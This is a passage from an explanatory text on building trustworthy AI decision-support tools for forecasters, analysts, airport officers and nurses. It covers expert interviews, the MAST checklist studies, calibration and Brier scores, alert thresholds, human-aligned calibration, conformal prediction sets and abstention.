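The published counts for training add up to 14 instead of 16. Three forecasters, all in the hail group, declined to give a first rating because they felt they knew too little. The other first ratings ranged from 2 to 8. The final ratings ranged from 3.5 to 9, and most were 7 or higher. One forecaster went from 2 to 8 but still wanted personal experience with the tool before trusting it further.

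The researchers told some forecasters that the product was AI and told others only that it was "new guidance". The difference in wording had no meaningful effect in the analyses they report. But both versions named the modelling technique, and two forecasters who hadn't been told it was AI later said the words "convolutional neural network" had made them think of AI. With only 16 people, a modest effect would have been easy to miss.

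Nearly everything the researchers showed the forecasters made the tools seem more trustworthy, so it matters whether each kind of information would also have made a bad tool seem more trustworthy. Verification data probably wouldn't have, because a worse model would have had worse results. Information about the developers might have, because forecasters liked that they knew the institutions and that the team included people with operational experience, and a respected team can still build a poor model.

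Verification data can only help people who know how to interpret it. The two forecasters it did not sway said they had too little information to interpret the statistics. Another correctly thought that the hail model did well on low-probability events, but doubted this reading because forecasting models usually do badly on them. To meet the requirement for verification data, the team therefore has to both publish the scores and check that forecasters draw the right conclusions from them.

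The interviews can't isolate the effect of any one attribute on the final rating, because every forecaster saw all the attributes for their prototype. Some of the rise may also have come from getting used to the product, since no comparison group spent the same 90 minutes with the researchers without seeing the attributes.

#### Training and live shifts

Forecasters in the survey wanted different things at different times, but at least half rated seven items as essential both for learning a tool and for using it. They wanted to compare its output with observations, know when it fails, know how well it verifies, and know how that compares with other tools. They also wanted to interact with it, know its input variables, and see which input values led to a given output.

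For training, forecasters also wanted to know why the tool works or fails, how it produces its output, and which data the developers used to train and calibrate it. Most considered it essential to examine its predictions for past cases. For live work, they wanted to compare its forecast with similar guidance for the same time and see how the forecast had changed from one run to the next, but they considered neither important for training.

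One forecaster wanted to learn how the model derived its probabilities before the storm season began, not on the day of a severe event. Since forecasters have the least time to read during live operations, a team would do better to put the full explanation and an archive of past cases, including failures, into a training course, and keep the live display for comparisons and recent changes. This advice rests on what forecasters said they wanted, and Cains and colleagues suggest comparing such statements with what forecasters do in training and live operations.

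The forecasters also asked what a new tool would add to the many they already had. They welcomed the storm-mode product immediately because storm mode is hard to predict and they had nothing like it. The hail product looked very similar to one they already used, as its developers had intended. A team should find out about such gaps before it starts work, because explaining a redundant tool won't make it worth a busy forecaster's time.

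### What experts contribute to the model

Interviews usually produce requirements for displays and training, but experts can also improve the model itself. Their most important contribution may be helping to choose the target, which is what the model learns to predict. Suppose a hospital wants an alert for deteriorating patients, and the developers use transfer to intensive care as the target. A nurse could tell them that transfers also depend on whether a bed is free, and that a patient who got much worse but recovered after prompt treatment on the ward would count as never having deteriorated. The model could therefore predict transfers very well and still miss deteriorating patients.

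Some storm-mode categories may be more useful to forecasters than others. One forecaster explained that a supercell suggests one set of hazards and a line of storms another, while disorganised storms suggest few hazards. Another struggled to interpret the disorganised category and doubted that it was useful. To find out whether a category is worth predicting, a team can ask users what they would do differently if they saw it. Intelligence analysts may first need to decide which question to answer. Four of the six whom Hepenstal and colleagues interviewed described working out the "right" question, which may differ from the one a customer first asked.

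Experts often also supply the labels, the answers a model learns from. People classified storm images by hand to train the storm-mode model. Several forecasters found this reassuring, but some also saw it as a source of uncertainty because they knew that storms are hard to classify and that experts disagree.

A team can measure that disagreement by having two experts label the same cases independently. Raw agreement is misleading because two people will sometimes agree by chance, so researchers often use a statistic called kappa:

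kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two forecasters label 100 storms and agree on 80. Each calls 60 per cent of the storms disorganised, 20 per cent supercells and 20 per cent lines. If they had assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 44 per cent of the storms. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.44) ÷ 0.56, or about 0.64, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The team should look at the 20 disputed storms before training a model. If the forecasters disagree because the definition is vague, the team can rewrite it. If the storms themselves are ambiguous, forcing each into one category hides uncertainty that users would want to know about.

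However, experts can agree on labels that are wrong. If they all share a blind spot, the model will learn it, and its output will reinforce their mistake. Where possible, a team should check labels against something the experts did not decide, such as a later measurement.

Experts can also judge which inputs are plausible. Five of the seven forecasters in the hail group found the product more trustworthy after seeing its input variables, partly because they used similar ones themselves. The other two did not, in one case because the list didn't show how sensitive the model was to each variable. Familiar inputs are a reasonable sign that a model isn't relying on implausible ones, but they don't show that it combines them well. Experts may be more useful for identifying missing inputs. MACHINA's operators mentioned bad weather and scheduled maintenance at a telescope as reasons an observation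 might fail.

Known hard cases are valuable because developers can turn them directly into tests. One Space Force interviewee said the current system would confuse two objects if they changed places while no telescope was observing them. A team could simulate that swap and check whether its new software detects it. Forecasters wanted the storm-mode model to have a longer training record that covered seasonal differences, and they wanted to know whether its data represented the whole country or one region. A team could respond by reporting results separately by season and region.

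Experts don't always agree about what counts as a problem. The developers had trained the storm-mode model on the output of one weather model and then applied it to the output of another, which is a form of distribution shift. Two forecasters trusted the product less when they learned this. Four trusted it more, some because the predicted storms appeared where they expected them from their experience with the second weather model. The developers could find out who was right by checking the forecasts made from the second weather model against real storms, but not by interviewing forecasters.

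### Turning professional standards into features

Experts are scarce and interviewing them takes time, but a team can save some of that time by starting from standards that a profession has already written down. American intelligence agencies have nine standards for judging analysts' reports, which include describing sources, stating uncertainty and considering alternatives. Blasch, Sung and Nguyen (2021), in *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation*, turned these standards into MAST, a checklist for AI systems. Raters score a system on each standard, using four levels from "poor" to "excellent".

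Cohen, Kim and colleagues (2024) built a design procedure, *PADTHAI-MM*, around the checklist. It has a preparatory step, numbered 0, and nine more. They tested it by designing two versions of READIT, a tool that summarises large collections of text for intelligence analysts. The "High-MAST" version was meant to score as well as possible on the checklist, while the "Low-MAST" version had only what analysts needed to complete the task.

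**Step 0** is to find an opportunity. The team interviews and surveys the people concerned to learn how they work and where they have trouble. After consulting intelligence specialists, the READIT team chose the task of monitoring social media for threats to national security.

In **Step 1**, the team sets goals for what the system will do. The team breaks the work into tasks, decides which tasks software could improve, and defines acceptable outputs, tolerable error rates and the consequences of failure. READIT was meant to use keywords to find relevant posts, estimate how influential each was, and summarise the most important.

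In **Step 2**, the team sets a target rating for each MAST criterion based on how much that criterion matters for the task. The team aimed for "excellent" on all nine criteria in the High-MAST version and "fair" in the Low-MAST version.

In **step 3**, the team invents features and estimates how much each would contribute to the ratings. One member of the READIT team drafted the features and proposed ratings. The computer scientists, industrial engineers and human-factors specialists then discussed them until they agreed.

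In **step 4**, the team combines features into mock-ups and looks for features that duplicate each other, crowd the screen or might confuse people. The team should show the mock-ups in a realistic scenario without telling evaluators what each feature is for. READIT's invented scenario was about public reaction to a new American consulate in London.

**Step 5** is to have people outside the team rate the mock-ups, preferably people who do the work. The READIT team recruited 43 people online, who imagined themselves as intelligence analysts and watched a narrated demonstration. They rated the High-MAST version significantly higher on eight of the nine criteria and also trusted it more.

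**Step 6** compares these results with the goals. READIT had met its MAST targets, but feedback from pilot participants and the project's stakeholders strongly suggested that the team couldn't turn it into a credible prototype for real analysts. The main obstacle was that no suitable set of social media posts existed to support the planned features, and creating one was beyond the project's scope. The online raters had no way of knowing this, so their ratings reflected how informative the demonstration looked, not whether anyone could build the tool.

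The team therefore changed the task so that analysts using READIT 2.0 would search thousands of fictional news reports for signs of a terrorist plot. The reports came from a 2011 data-analysis competition, so the team knew the correct answer. Stakeholders confirmed that the new task was close enough to analysts' real work. The table shows how the team mapped features of the High-MAST version to the criteria.

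| Criterion | What raters judge | Examples in High-MAST READIT 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | Whether users can identify the sources and methods behind a result | Descriptions of the documents, training data and possible biases |
| Uncertainty | Whether the system indicates and explains uncertainty | Scores for how well keywords fit a topic and how similar topics are |
| Distinguishing | Whether users can tell results from underlying data | Original documents alongside summaries |
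| Analysis of alternatives | Whether the system offers other plausible results | Reordering topics by similarity |
| Customer relevance | Whether the information is useful to the user | Filters for location and topic |
| Logic | Whether users can see how the system reached a result | Details of how it prepared and grouped documents |
| Change | Whether users can compare a result with earlier analyses | Information on similar searches by other agencies |
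| Accuracy | Whether judgements are as accurate as the information allows | A page about the system, and topic clusters |
| Visualisation | Whether graphics clarify the analysis | Topic clusters, a similarity grid and a timeline |

Mapping features to criteria makes a vague aim such as "be transparent" concrete enough to build. But a feature can nominally meet a criterion without giving users what they need. For the uncertainty criterion, READIT showed how strongly a word was associated with a topic. That score doesn't measure how likely a conclusion is to be wrong, which an analyst needs to know when deciding whether a plot is real.

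**Step 7** is to build a working prototype. **Step 8** is to have likely users carry out realistic tasks with it and rate it. Cohen and colleagues also strongly encourage teams to measure how far users follow the system's recommendations and how good their decisions are. For READIT 2.0, 23 analysts from the US Department of Homeland Security each used one of the two versions, assigned at random. Those with the High-MAST version gave it significantly higher scores on the "purpose" part of a trust questionnaire, which covered their belief that the system would help with their task. They also took about ten minutes longer on average.

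**Step 9** is to decide whether to revise the prototype, implement it or go back to an earlier concept. The team judged that READIT 2.0 had met its goals and stopped there, because it had built the tool for research.

### Do better ratings mean better decisions?

Cohen and colleagues take the higher ratings as support for their procedure. The ratings do suggest that designers can use the checklist to make a system that users perceive as more trustworthy, but they don't measure whether the checklist also helps users make better decisions. *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (Salehi, Ba and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence on that question, reporting the READIT test in more detail along with a larger experiment.

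In the READIT test, each analyst wrote a 250-word report naming the type of terrorist activity and the group behind it. The researchers had included misleading documents that pointed to other plausible threats. They graded the reports from 1 to 5 by how much of the content came from the real plot and how much from the false leads. Analysts with the High-MAST version averaged 2.82, and those with the Low-MAST version averaged 3.33.

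That difference could be due to chance, and with 11 analysts in one group and 12 in the other, the test could not have detected a modest effect. The published averages and spreads are compatible with the extra features making reports anywhere from about two points worse to about one point better. So the test doesn't show that the features did harm, but it provides no evidence that they helped. The difference in response times was not statistically significant either, so the ten extra minutes may be due to chance.

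The rise in trust is also uncertain. Of the several trust measures the researchers compared, only the "purpose" scale showed a significant difference, and making more comparisons raises the chance that one will look significant by accident. Ratings for customer relevance were almost identical, at 3.18 and 3.17 out of 4. This was also the only criterion on which the online raters had seen no difference between the mock-ups. It comes closest to measuring whether the tool gives users something they need, and the added features did not improve it.

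High-MAST READIT may have misled people by showing more frequent topics as larger bubbles. In pilot tests, people who weren't analysts took a large bubble to mean an important topic. This is a serious misreading when the task is to find a plot that has gone unnoticed for months. The team explained the bubbles in its introductory video but didn't check whether the analysts had understood.

The larger experiment used Facewise, a simulated airport system that compares the photograph on an identity document with one taken at the checkpoint and indicates whether they show the same person. Salehi and colleagues analysed results from 146 US airport security officers, half of whom used a High-MAST version and half a Low-MAST one. The High-MAST version added a confidence score, warnings when confidence was low, checks on the document, and a page of explanation. Every officer made an initial judgement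 before seeing the system's answer.

Officers rated the High-MAST version higher than the Low-MAST version on all nine criteria and on a general trust questionnaire (4.62 versus 4.18 out of 7). They also took longer over each pair of photographs with the High-MAST version, 13.3 seconds instead of 11.3. Their accuracy was 77 per cent with the High-MAST version and 75 per cent with the Low-MAST version, but this difference was not statistically significant.

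Both versions used the same face-recognition model. It had been 95 per cent accurate in earlier tests, but only about 56 per cent accurate on a database of difficult faces that supplied many of the researchers' pairs. Yet officers rated the High-MAST version significantly higher for accuracy. The features the team had added under the accuracy heading changed what officers knew about the model's answers without making the model more accurate.

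The rating method may explain part of this. Officers saw each criterion as a question with a description of the relevant features. For the accuracy criterion, they read that the High-MAST version had a confidence score and the Low-MAST version did not. An officer could reasonably give the version with more features a better rating without believing that its answers were more often correct, in which case the ratings mostly show that users noticed the added features.

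The team also used the same confidence score for uncertainty and accuracy, and derived from it the two probabilities, "similar" and "dissimilar", that it counted as an analysis of alternatives. A system can therefore do well on three criteria with one number, but if that number is wrong, it can badly mislead its users on all three.

Salehi and colleagues did not examine whether officers' trust matched the system's performance, and overall accuracy doesn't measure this. Suppose Facewise is right on 50 of 80 pairs. One officer accepts 45 of the right answers and 13 of the 30 wrong ones, overruling the other 17, so she makes 62 correct decisions. Another officer accepts only 38 of the right answers but also only 6 of the wrong ones, overruling the other 24, so he makes 62 correct decisions too. If the High-MAST features led officers like him to behave like her, over-reliance would more than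 double with no change in accuracy.

The experiment's design could reveal such a change, because officers committed to a judgement before they saw the answer. Researchers could count the overturned and corrected judgements, as Rosbach and colleagues did with the pathologists. Cohen and colleagues mention a closer analysis of a face-matching task, which found that how people interacted with the system helped explain when MAST features improved decisions. Overturned and corrected judgements would be harder to count for READIT, because the tool gives no recommendation that is plainly right or wrong.

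The forecaster interviews have the same gap. Cains and colleagues asked how trustworthy the hail and storm-mode products seemed, but not what warnings forecasters would issue with them. A forecaster who rated a product 8 might follow it on a day when it was badly wrong, or might know when to disregard it. When a design team sets error rates for the system in step 1, before building anything, it can also limit how often users follow a wrong output and treat that limit as a requirement alongside the trustworthiness ratings.

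## What must the statistics provide before a score deserves trust?

Users can reject wrong outputs more easily if something on the screen distinguishes them from right ones. The High-MAST version of Facewise gave airport officers a confidence score for this purpose. Such a score can help only if it matches how often the predicted event happens and differs between cases that turn out differently.

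### Calibration and the Brier score

Suppose an analytic gives each case a score b between 0 and 1, and the outcome Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score is perfectly calibrated if, for every value of b,

P(Y = 1 | score = b) = b

The predicted event must happen as often as the score indicates. A finite record can't establish this exactly, so a team checks that the observed frequency is close to the score.

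Teams usually check calibration with a reliability diagram. They group past cases with similar scores and plot one point for each group, with the average score on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency of the event on the vertical axis. If the scores are perfectly calibrated, every point falls on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means the event happened less often than the score implied, and a point above it means more often. If the points form a line flatter than the diagonal, the analytic is overconfident, because its high scores are too high and its low scores too low. If the line is steeper than the diagonal, the analytic is underconfident.

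Each point also needs to show its number of cases. If an analytic gives each of 20 cases a score of 80 per cent, 16 events would match the score exactly, but 14 would not be unusual even if the tool were perfectly calibrated.

Calibration alone is a low standard. If hail falls on 30 per cent of days in the season, a forecaster could forecast 30 per cent every day and be perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts would never help anyone decide which day needs a warning.

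The Brier score penalises this. It is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the forecast for case i, yᵢ is its outcome and N is the number of cases. In 1973 Murphy showed how to split the score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- reliability = (1/N) Σ nₖ(pₖ − oₖ)²
- resolution = (1/N) Σ nₖ(oₖ − o)²
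- uncertainty = o(1 − o)

The sums run over groups of cases with the same forecast. Group k has nₖ cases, a forecast of pₖ and an observed frequency of oₖ, and o is the base rate. Despite its name, reliability measures calibration error, so zero is best. Resolution measures how far the groups' outcomes differ from the base rate, so higher is better. (Lee and See use "resolution" for a quality of a person's trust.) Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, so no forecaster can change it.

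Suppose hail falls on 30 of 100 days. An analytic classifies 50 of the days as quiet and 50 as threatening. Hail falls on 5 of the quiet days and 25 of the threatening ones.

| Forecast | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% every day | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 10% on quiet days, 50% on threatening days | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| 0% on quiet days, 80% on threatening days | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

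The overconfident forecast in the last row has the worst score, although it separates the days as well as the forecast above it. Statisticians can repair it by replacing 0 per cent with 10 per cent and 80 per cent with 50 per cent, a step called recalibration. They can't repair the constant forecast this way, because it contains no information about which days are dangerous. A team should therefore ask for both calibration and resolution, and worry more about poor resolution than poor calibration.

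The same distinction applies when an analytic reports confidence in its answers. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) notes that a model can be calibrated on average while giving its right and wrong answers the same confidence, and finds this on some of its datasets. Users of such a tool would know how often it errs but could not use its confidence to tell which answers are wrong.

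### Base rates and thresholds

Many users see only an alert, which fires when a score crosses a threshold. An alert's sensitivity is the share of deteriorating patients for whom it fires, and its specificity is the share of other patients for whom it does not fire. Suppose a ward alert has a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent. The table shows the results for 1,000 patients at two base rates.

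| | Base rate 5% | Base rate 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 50 | 20 |
| True alerts | 40 | 16 |
| Missed patients | 10 | 4 |
| False alerts | 95 | 98 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 30% | 14% |

The general formula for the last row is:

share right = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

A manager could truthfully tell nurses that this model is "90% accurate", since it classifies 895 of the 1,000 patients correctly at the higher base rate and 898 at the lower. A nurse could easily think this means that nine in ten alerts are right. She may rely on the alerts too much at first, then decide the tool is broken after a few weeks in which seven in ten are false. Yet at the 5 per cent base rate, a patient with an alert is about 25 times as likely to deteriorate as one without.

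Accuracy is also a poor summary because a tool that never raised an alert would be 95 per cent accurate on that ward. It would be more useful to tell the nurses that about three in ten of the actual tool's alerts are right, and that it misses one deteriorating patient in five.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose a stricter threshold lowers sensitivity to 60 per cent and raises specificity to 96 per cent. At the 5 per cent base rate, the ward gets 30 true alerts and 38 false ones, so 44 per cent of the alerts are correct. The nurses get 57 fewer false alarms, but the tool misses 10 more patients. The stricter threshold is worthwhile only if missing a patient does less than 5.7 times as much harm as a false alarm.

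With a calibrated score, the team can work out the threshold from those costs. Responding to a patient is worthwhile when the probability of deterioration is above

cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If missing a patient does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold is 10 per cent. Clinicians should judge these harms, because statisticians have no special knowledge of how bad a missed patient is. This calculation assumes that every false alarm does the same harm. If nurses start to ignore alerts after too many false ones, a low threshold does more harm than the calculation suggests.

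### What an average can hide

A risk score can be well calibrated across all patients and still mislead the nurses on each ward. Suppose 400 patients get a score of 20 per cent and 80 of them deteriorate, so the score matches the overall rate. If 200 were surgical patients, of whom 20 deteriorated, and 200 were medical patients, of whom 60 did, the score was twice the true rate on the surgical ward and two-thirds of it on the medical ward.

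A team should check a score's calibration separately for each ward, hospital and patient group that matters. Multicalibration is a stricter standard that requires the score to be calibrated in many groups at once. Both need enough cases in every group, and these are hard to get for rare conditions. If a team has 40 past patients with a rare disease and two of them deteriorated, that result is about equally likely whether the true rate is 2 per cent or 10 per cent. The team should then tell users that it could not check the score for these patients.

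Checks against past data also inherit any faults in the data. McGovern, Tissot and Bostrom (2024), in *Developing trustworthy AI for weather and climate*, warn that training data may not represent the places or events a model is meant for. They report that predictions of tropical cyclones forming are more likely after sunrise than before it, because of how institutions examine visible-light satellite images. If a team used labels with this pattern, its score could match them perfectly and still be wrong about the storms.

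Calibration can also fail when an analytic moves to a new setting. If developers calibrate the ward alert at the hospital with a 5 per cent base rate, they will tell users that an alert means a 30 per cent risk. At the hospital with a 2 per cent base rate, the true risk is 14 per cent, even though sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. Statisticians can correct this mild form of distribution shift once they know the new base rate. A score is harder to correct when the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes, for example when a new treatment makes a once-dangerous blood test result less worrying.

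Tomsett and colleagues argue that developers can't guarantee a model's performance on data unlike its training data, however much training data they used. In the military operations they discuss, conditions change quickly, adversaries may manipulate the data, and analysts have little time to label new examples. To warn users when an input is unfamiliar, a model has to estimate how far that input lies from its training data. Bayesian methods do this by treating the model's parameters as uncertain. In evidential learning, the model estimates how much evidence supports each answer, and when there is little evidence, the range of possible probabilities is wide. Tomsett and colleagues consider these approaches promising but not yet fully reliable, so a team still has to check calibration after release.

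### Why a calibrated score can still mislead

The tests so far evaluate the score as if it were the user's only information. But a nurse also sees the patient, so a score that is calibrated over all patients can still mislead her when she combines it with what she knows. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) analysed this problem mathematically in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*.

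In an invented example, a tool uses vital signs to estimate whether patients would benefit from a treatment with serious side effects. A nurse decides whether she is worried before looking at the score.

| Nurse's view | Tool's score | Patients | Would benefit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 40% | 40 | 34 | 85% |
| Worried | 60% | 80 | 56 | 70% |
| Not worried | 40% | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| Not worried | 60% | 20 | 4 | 20% |

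The tool is perfectly calibrated, because 40 of the 100 patients with a score of 40 per cent would benefit, as would 60 of the 100 with a score of 60 per cent. The nurse's judgement is also informative. But among the patients who worry her, those with the lower score are more likely to benefit. This could happen if poor vital signs cause much of her worry when the score is high. When the score is low, she must have noticed something else, such as confusion, that the tool can't detect.

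Suppose a needless treatment does four times as much harm as a needed one does good. Treatment is worthwhile only when the chance that a patient needs it is above 80 per cent, so the best policy is to treat only the 40 worrying patients with the lower score. This gives 34 units of benefit and 24 of harm, a net gain of 10. But a nurse who assumes that a higher score is a stronger reason to treat would also treat the 80 worrying patients with the higher score, for an overall net loss of 30. Under that assumption, her best option is to treat nobody.

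Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a user rational if greater confidence, whether hers or the tool's, never makes her less likely to act. They prove that in infinitely many situations, such a user can't reach the best policy with a perfectly calibrated score. This can happen even if the score is the true probability given all the tool's data. The word "rational" overstates how sensible this behavior is, because a nurse who had seen the table would sensibly reverse her rule. But nurses don't have such a table, and few would guess that they should treat a patient because the score is lower.

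#### What alignment adds

Their solution is a condition called human alignment. Let h be the user's confidence that the event will happen before she sees the score, and b the score. Perfect alignment means that

P(Y = 1 | h, b) ≤ P(Y = 1 | h′, b′) whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′

If the user and the tool are both at least as confident about one group of cases as about another, the event must be at least as common in the first group. The user and the tool don't have to agree. When this condition holds, a rational user could follow at least one of the best policies. When it holds only approximately, the most she can lose is proportional to the size of the violation.

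A team can achieve alignment by multicalibrating the score within each level of the user's confidence. In the example, the tool would show a worried nurse 85 per cent instead of 40, and 70 per cent instead of 60. The software would have to record her judgement before showing the score, which takes time. The team would also need enough past cases at each level of confidence. The new score would already include the nurse's worry, so she would count it twice if she raised the number further because she was worried.

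#### Tests of alignment

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez reanalysed 15,063 predictions by 471 Americans. The participants judged the period of a painting, whether a text was sarcastic, which city a photograph showed, or whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They stated how confident they were before and after seeing a classifier's confidence. On average, the higher the classifier's confidence, the further participants moved their own towards it, however confident they had been at first.

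Advice improved people's judgements in all four tasks. People with advice did better than the classifier alone only in the city task, where alignment was nearly perfect. This fits the theory, but the tasks differed in many other ways. The paper urges caution because it did not compare aligned and misaligned scores within a single task.

In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) had 703 people play a card game. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black cards and guessed the colour of a card drawn at random. They then saw an AI's probability that the card was red and could change their guess. The researchers calibrated this probability in three groups of about 100 people, but varied alignment by skewing which cards people saw. In the least aligned group, people tended to see too few red cards when the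 AI's probability of red was too low.

Participants whose first guess was not the best one switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often in the better-aligned groups than in the least aligned group. The least aligned group had the lowest measured calibration error of the three, so an ordinary calibration check would not have found the problem.

However, the groups differed in what people saw as well as in alignment. A fourth group gives a cleaner test because it saw cards skewed in the same way as the least aligned group, but with AI scores that the researchers had multicalibrated to people's confidence. Multicalibration improved final guesses by only about 2 percentage points. The evidence for this improvement was strong when people's first guess had been the best one and weak when it had not. The researchers expect finer adjustments or more data to help more.

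Alignment might also make a tool easier to learn. If a user has four levels of confidence and the tool has 12 possible scores, she may have to learn the right action for 48 combinations. With perfect alignment, she needs only four cut-off scores, one for each level of her confidence. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) measures this difficulty as regret, the total benefit a learner loses before she finds the best policy. Over T cases, with H levels of human confidence and B possible scores, worst-case regret grows at least as fast as √(H × B × T). With perfect alignment, a learner can limit regret to the order of √(H × T × log T), which doesn't depend on the number of possible scores.

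The learner in this proof is an algorithm that is shown the outcome of every case, whatever it decides. A nurse who treats a patient, however, may never find out whether the patient would have recovered without treatment. The result therefore shows that alignment makes the problem easier, but it does not show how fast nurses would learn.

A score that is well calibrated for the model may also be a poor aid for training people to estimate probabilities themselves. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that images of white blood cells were cancerous. They practised with a neural network that was 94 per cent accurate, then worked without it. During practice, some saw the network's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy, while others saw recalibrated, more extreme probabilities or answers without probabilities.

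Only the group that saw the cautious version became better calibrated. Its reliability score, where lower is better, fell from 0.063 to about 0.041. Its resolution didn't clearly improve more than the other groups' did, so these participants probably learned to give less extreme answers in general more than they learned which cells were hard to judge.

The experiment measured what novices did once they no longer had the AI, so it doesn't justify giving professionals a miscalibrated score in live work. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) cites earlier research in which exaggerated AI confidence improved people's decisions. But how users read displayed confidence is a matter of display design, and a team that wants to adjust the display still needs a calibrated score to start from.

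### Sets of answers

An analytic can also express uncertainty by giving a set of possible answers. Conformal prediction builds these sets so that they contain the true answer at a rate the team chooses in advance. It works with any model that scores each possible answer.

Suppose a team wants a storm-mode model's sets to contain the true type of storm at least 90 per cent of the time. It takes 99 past storms that it did not use for training. For each one, it calculates 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true type, so a high number means that the model did badly. It then sorts the 99 numbers and takes the 90th smallest as its threshold. (In general, for n cases and an error rate of α, this is number (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.)

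If the threshold is 0.85, each new set includes every storm type with a probability of at least 0.15. A storm with probabilities of 0.70 for a supercell, 0.20 for a line and 0.10 for disorganised gets the set "supercell or line". A storm with 0.92 for a supercell gets "supercell" alone. Larger sets therefore indicate more uncertainty.

The guarantee, called coverage, is that

P(true answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

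Conformal prediction's coverage guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, but a poor model will tend to produce large prediction sets. The guarantee assumes only that the old and new cases are exchangeable, which roughly means that the new case could just as well have been one of the old ones. Distribution shift breaks this assumption.

Coverage is also an average. A team can achieve 90 per cent coverage on 100 storms if its prediction sets contain the true answer for all 90 storms of common types and for none of the ten rare ones. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) therefore measures the accuracy of decisions separately for each class. An adjusted method improved accuracy for the worst classes and reduced it only slightly for the best, but the test used simulated decision-makers instead of people.

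#### Do sets improve human decisions?

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) ran a preregistered randomised trial with 450 people. Participants identified objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, emotions in online comments, or types of named entity in sentences. Some worked unaided, some saw the model's three most likely answers, and some saw conformal sets with the same coverage as those three answers.

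People with conformal sets were more accurate than both other groups in all three tasks, though not consistently faster. In the emotion task, they were right 59.1 per cent of the time, compared with 55.4 per cent for those who always saw three answers. Conformal sets were smaller on average, and their size showed which cases were difficult, but the trial can't fully separate the effects of these two advantages.

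Despite these gains, people with the sets were right less often than the model's top answer in the emotion and named-entity tasks. In the photograph task, they did better than the model overall, but for several objects that the model recognised poorly, including bandages and batteries, they tended to do worse than people working alone. None of the tasks needed specialist knowledge, so a professional with useful information that the model lacks might do better.

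Participants in that trial could ignore the set. Straitouri and colleagues had proposed making people choose from it, but had tested the idea only with simulated experts. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) then tested it on 2,751 people in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*. The participants sorted images into 16 categories. Some had to choose from the set, while others could pick "Other" and give a different answer. Those who had to choose from the set were more accurate across the range of competitive error rates. People alone were right 76 per cent of the time and the classifier 84.8 per cent, so many of the answers people gave from outside the set were probably worse than those in it.

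Forcing users to choose from the set makes the error rate critical. With a high error rate, sets are small and easy to choose from, but more of them leave out the true answer, so the user is certain to be wrong. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez search for the best error rate with an algorithm that learns about several error rates from each response. If someone picks the right answer from a set of five, the algorithm assumes that she would also have picked it from a smaller set that contained it. This assumption can't be tested directly, but people were generally more accurate with smaller sets that contained the true answer, except on very easy images.

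Under this restriction, a forecaster who can see that a storm is disorganised couldn't record this if the set was "supercell or line". Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, study this kind of harm, in which someone who would have been right without the system is wrong with it. Their method keeps the frequency of such harm below a limit the team chooses, though it too relies on an assumption that nobody can verify. They found a trade-off between accuracy and harm, so the most accurate setting may overturn more correct judgements than a hospital would accept.

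*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) raises the more basic objection that a prediction set doesn't show which of its answers is more likely. "Supercell or line" could mean that the two are equally likely or that one is four times as likely as the other. A forecaster who would act differently in those cases also needs calibrated probabilities. A rational user can work out from them what to do once she knows how bad each error would be.

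### When the analytic should abstain

For a yes-or-no question, a set that contains both answers amounts to giving no answer. With abstention, the analytic explicitly gives no answer when its confidence is below a threshold. In a related arrangement, algorithmic triage, software assigns each case to the model or a person.

Suppose a model is right in 880 of 1,000 cases. If it abstains on the 200 where it is least confident, it might be right in 760 of the remaining 800, or 95 per cent. Users can then rely on its answers more safely, but only because its confidence tends to be higher when it is right. If its confidence were the same for right and wrong answers, abstaining on 200 cases would leave its accuracy at 88 per cent and withhold 176 correct answers.

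Abstention also leaves the difficult cases to people. Cresswell and colleagues found that unaided participants did worse on the cases for which the model produced larger sets. If the cases that are hard for the model are also hard for professionals, they will have no help where they most need it, and a team should allow them more time for these cases. Abstention must look different from a negative result. If a ward tool shows nothing when it abstains, nurses will take the lack of an alert as reassurance.

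Cresswell and colleagues, and Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, compared ways of presenting sets. Their experiments didn't compare tools that abstain with tools that always answer, so they don't show whether abstaining leads people to make better decisions.

### Confidence from language models

Analytics built on language models often produce text, such as a summary of a patient's notes, and a summary has no single probability of being correct. The model calculates a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. But these probabilities describe wording, so a true statement can have a low probability if there are many ways to phrase it, and a stock phrase can have a high one even when it is false.

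The problem is easier if the model has to choose from a fixed list of answers. Researchers can then plot its probability for each answer on a reliability diagram, and they have used these probabilities to apply conformal prediction to multiple-choice questions.

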